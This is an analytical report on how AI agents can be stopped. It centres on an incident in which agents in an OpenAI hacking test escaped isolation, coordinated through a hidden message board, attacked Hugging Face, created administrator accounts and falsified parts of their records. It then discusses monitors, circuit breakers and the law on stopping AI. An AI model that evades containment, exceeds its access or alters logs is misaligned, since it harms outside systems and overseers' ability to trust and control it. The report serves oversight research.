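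Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They read the records of about 1,300 agents. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

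OpenAI published its own account of what happened before and after the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes a shared internal service unavailable |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised the service and takes it offline |
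| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet, and the main message board begins |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model chiefly responsible |
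| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

### What a rate trigger could have counted

Neither METR nor OpenAI tested a rate trigger on these events, so what follows is inference from their figures.

The simplest signal is the number of messages between agents. OpenAI meant the agents to be separate, so the normal number was zero. A trigger set at 100 messages in an hour would almost certainly have fired on the first night, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face. A trigger set at one message would have fired sooner, and the length of the counting period would hardly have mattered.

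But OpenAI had no counter for messages it did not expect. METR worked out the totals afterwards, partly by reconstructing when agents had sent the messages. A company can count total requests to a shared service without knowing that some of them carry messages, but the extra traffic might be hard to notice. Spread over the five days, 70,000 messages and files come to about 600 an hour. If 20,000 agents each made ten ordinary requests an hour (invented figures), the messages and files would have added 0.3 per cent to the total. Agents reading the board would have added more. The rate of messages peaked on 11 July, when the attack was already under way.

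Counting each agent's requests separately would make the busiest ones stand out. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. A cap on fan-out could have limited the coordinator, but only if the software delivering the messages had enforced it. A cap on depth would also have needed a record of where each assignment came from, which the board was not designed to keep.

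The number of attacking agents, 700 in this case, is a poor trigger for a pause because someone must establish that an agent is attacking before counting it, and a single agent can do serious damage. Connections to outside systems would have been a better signal. These agents were supposed to have no internet access, so the first unauthorised connection, on 8 July, was enough reason to stop the test.

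Message limits close to zero suit agents that should never communicate. They would not work in the markets that Tomašev and colleagues or Reid and colleagues describe, where agents are supposed to exchange messages. Six hundred messages an hour among 1,200 agents is one message per agent every two hours, which would be light traffic for such a market.

### Signals other than pace

OpenAI's figures also suggest that a smaller budget per task might have kept many agents off the board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. But smaller budgets would have made the test less useful, because OpenAI had set large ones to find the models' maximum ability. Removing the impossible tasks would have avoided this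 conflict, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

A monitor that judges what an agent is doing can catch a harmful action at any pace. In OpenAI's programming product, a second model reviews actions that need special permission. This reviewer was not part of the tests, but OpenAI later ran it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This was a company's preliminary check of its own product, made after it knew what to look for, and OpenAI gave no false alarm rate.

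Any such monitor needs records that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both may be right if METR and OpenAI examined different records. Even so, a counter is safer outside the software it limits, as Knight Capital's misplaced share counter also suggests.

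### An alert without a stop

OpenAI received an alert on 27 June. Its staff investigated, connected the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them during this period. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

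With an automatic pause, the staff would have needed a reason to restart the test rather than a reason to stop it. The pause might not have prevented the later attack, since somebody could have restarted the test the same day. OpenAI does not say how often the tool raised alerts about harmless activity, so it is unknown how many pauses would have been needless.

The outage of 4 July stopped the agents using that service, much as the overloaded order systems of 1987 stopped some trading. OpenAI then repaired the faults it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way through.

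This is a difficult case for the reset rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which allows a restart after the overseers have classified and contained the anomaly. OpenAI had classified the problem as a compromised service and closed the routes it knew about, but the people leading its response did not recognise the importance of the message board. They could have satisfied the rule in good faith and restarted too early. A trial with a few hundred agents, like the trial call of a half-open software breaker, might have shown whether agents were still communicating. Even a trial could have missed the problem, because a small group may not behave like a large one.

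### Ten days to the last shutdown

OpenAI stopped the active hacking tests soon after it began to investigate the alert of 19 July, but shutting down everything related took until 29 July. Staff reported by 23 July that all work using the family of models had been shut down, but they later found another version still running with little traffic. The last part of a shutdown can take much longer than the rest when nobody has a complete list of what is running.

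OpenAI is developing a tool that would let its staff halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. The tool should shorten the time between a decision to stop and the last action, but it can't shorten the time before that decision. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to act came on 19 July, so even an instant shutdown that day would not have prevented any of the attack. The company also plans new detectors, including some that respond to unusual volumes of network traffic.

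Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If staff had only paused the agents and later resumed them, the next group could have continued from the same point. A reset rule for agents therefore needs to cover shared files, accounts and passwords as well as the agents.

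### Work that continues elsewhere

Before an agent receives a stop signal, it may have placed an order, changed another company's records or given work to other agents. Stopping it doesn't undo any of this, and its sub-agents may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stopped agent pass the signal to its sub-agents, that each agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

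The time limit works even if the signal gets lost. Suppose every sub-agent must renew its permission every ten minutes. If the main agent stops and nobody tells the sub-agents, they will all stop within ten minutes. But if the system that renews permissions fails, healthy agents stop as well. AWS had a similar problem with its server leases in October 2025.

Work that passes between agents with different owners is harder to stop. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track every process that an agent has started or delegated, and to register each agent under a permanent identity linked to its legal owner. The operator would then know whom to contact, and an owner could not escape a limit by registering the same agent many times. On the open internet, registration is voluntary. Reid and colleagues note that even where agents have credentials, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who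 might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Short expiry dates help, but they are poorly suited to agents that run for months.

A pause in one market can also move activity to another. If agents can buy the same goods on three platforms and one halts, the orders may go to the other two, which could push those platforms past their own limits. The Brady task force wanted shares, futures and options to halt together for a related reason. Exchanges had a regulator that could approve a joint rule, but Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has yet brought the operators of agent platforms together to write one.

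The July incident shows that the organisation that detects an attack by AI agents may not be the one that can stop them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own systems, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know that they were attacking anyone. The two companies were in contact from the day after Hugging Face's announcement, but took four days from the announcement to connect their investigations. Comparing stolen passwords that each had found separately helped them do so.

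### When stopping does harm

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older machines that people sometimes have to stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause is also dangerous, because a sudden stop can injure riders. Stopping a process plant is more complicated, because its parts must shut down in a set order.

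An agent can be more like the plant than the escalator, because halting it partway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system and deletes each old record before writing its replacement. A halt between those two steps loses a record. If the agent writes the new record first, the worst result is a duplicate. Designers can arrange many tasks so that a halt at any point does little harm, but they have to do it before anyone needs the breaker.

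Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as essential, and most owners would have a reason to claim that their own agents qualify. If the exempt agents produced a third of the traffic, a fault among them could continue at a third of its original pace throughout the pause. The researchers also call for procedures that let agents resume safely after a stop that proves unnecessary.

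A stop can also reach much further than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a new filter against the method, restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

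That restart depended on evidence that the company had dealt with the stated problem, which Perez considers a good feature that most current rules lack. The scope of the pause depended on what Anthropic's systems could separate. A company that can switch off a single customer, country or type of task can obey a narrow order without shutting down more than it covers, but it has to build those divisions beforehand.

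### What the law says about stopping AI

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and similar instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping an AI system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again.

The rules that do mention stopping mostly describe a kind of switch. The EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or something similar, and a Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A California bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2026 a member of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. These phrases describe a way to stop a system, but not a signal or limit at which it must pause by itself.

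Congress had enacted no system of rules for stopping AI by early October 2026, according to Perez. The president signed an executive order in June that recognises the risks of advanced AI and agents but does not specify who may order a company to halt one. State laws on AI require reports, assessments or disclosures but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. The order to Anthropic was an export-control measure, and the government did not publish it or state its legal basis.

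Perez also used two language models from different companies to classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm, under rules fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic, social and information-related harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system or an institution to use that authority, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

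The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop faulty systems, because a system that someone stops in time may cause no harm and so never enter the collection. Two language models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. But the difference between the types of harm fits two cases described earlier. Australia's employment department could stop its unlawful cancellations but had no rule for doing so, while OpenAI had full authority over its agents but needed days to find and shut down everything related to them.

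### Who answers for a wrong stop

Perez argues that the law should settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. The proposed reforms include a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and an emergency power to order the companies that supply the infrastructure to stop one. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. Perez would also prepare for stops that fail, for example by keeping alternatives that don't depend on AI.

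Several points of control would make it harder for an agent to keep running somewhere else, but they would also let more people cause an unnecessary stop. If each of five companies along a chain wrongly halts it once a year on average, the chain stops unnecessarily about five times a year. Requiring two of them to agree would reduce false stops but make stopping slower, and agents can take many actions during even a short phone call.

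Who is liable for losses affects whether anyone uses the power to halt agents. If a marketplace halts all its agents for an hour because of a false alarm, every owner who loses a sale knows which company caused the loss. If the marketplace waits and a real failure spreads, the losses may be much larger, but each victim will find it harder to prove that an earlier halt would have prevented their loss. An operator worried about lawsuits might therefore wait too long. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for a halt that affects other platforms, and Perez finds that American law does not assign responsibility for a stop that fails, comes too late or should not have happened.

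An automatic trigger would not settle this, because somebody still has to choose the limit. A marketplace could reduce the uncertainty by including the limits, or at least the procedure for setting them, in the terms that every owner accepts before joining. American stock exchanges similarly set out the conditions for trading halts in published rules that the SEC approves. Publishing the exact limits would reveal them to the agents, so a marketplace that wants to keep them secret could instead show them to an independent auditor and promise owners only that it will follow them. Such terms bind only the owners who accept them, so they would not protect the marketplace's operator against claims from an outside company whose agents depended on the marketplace.
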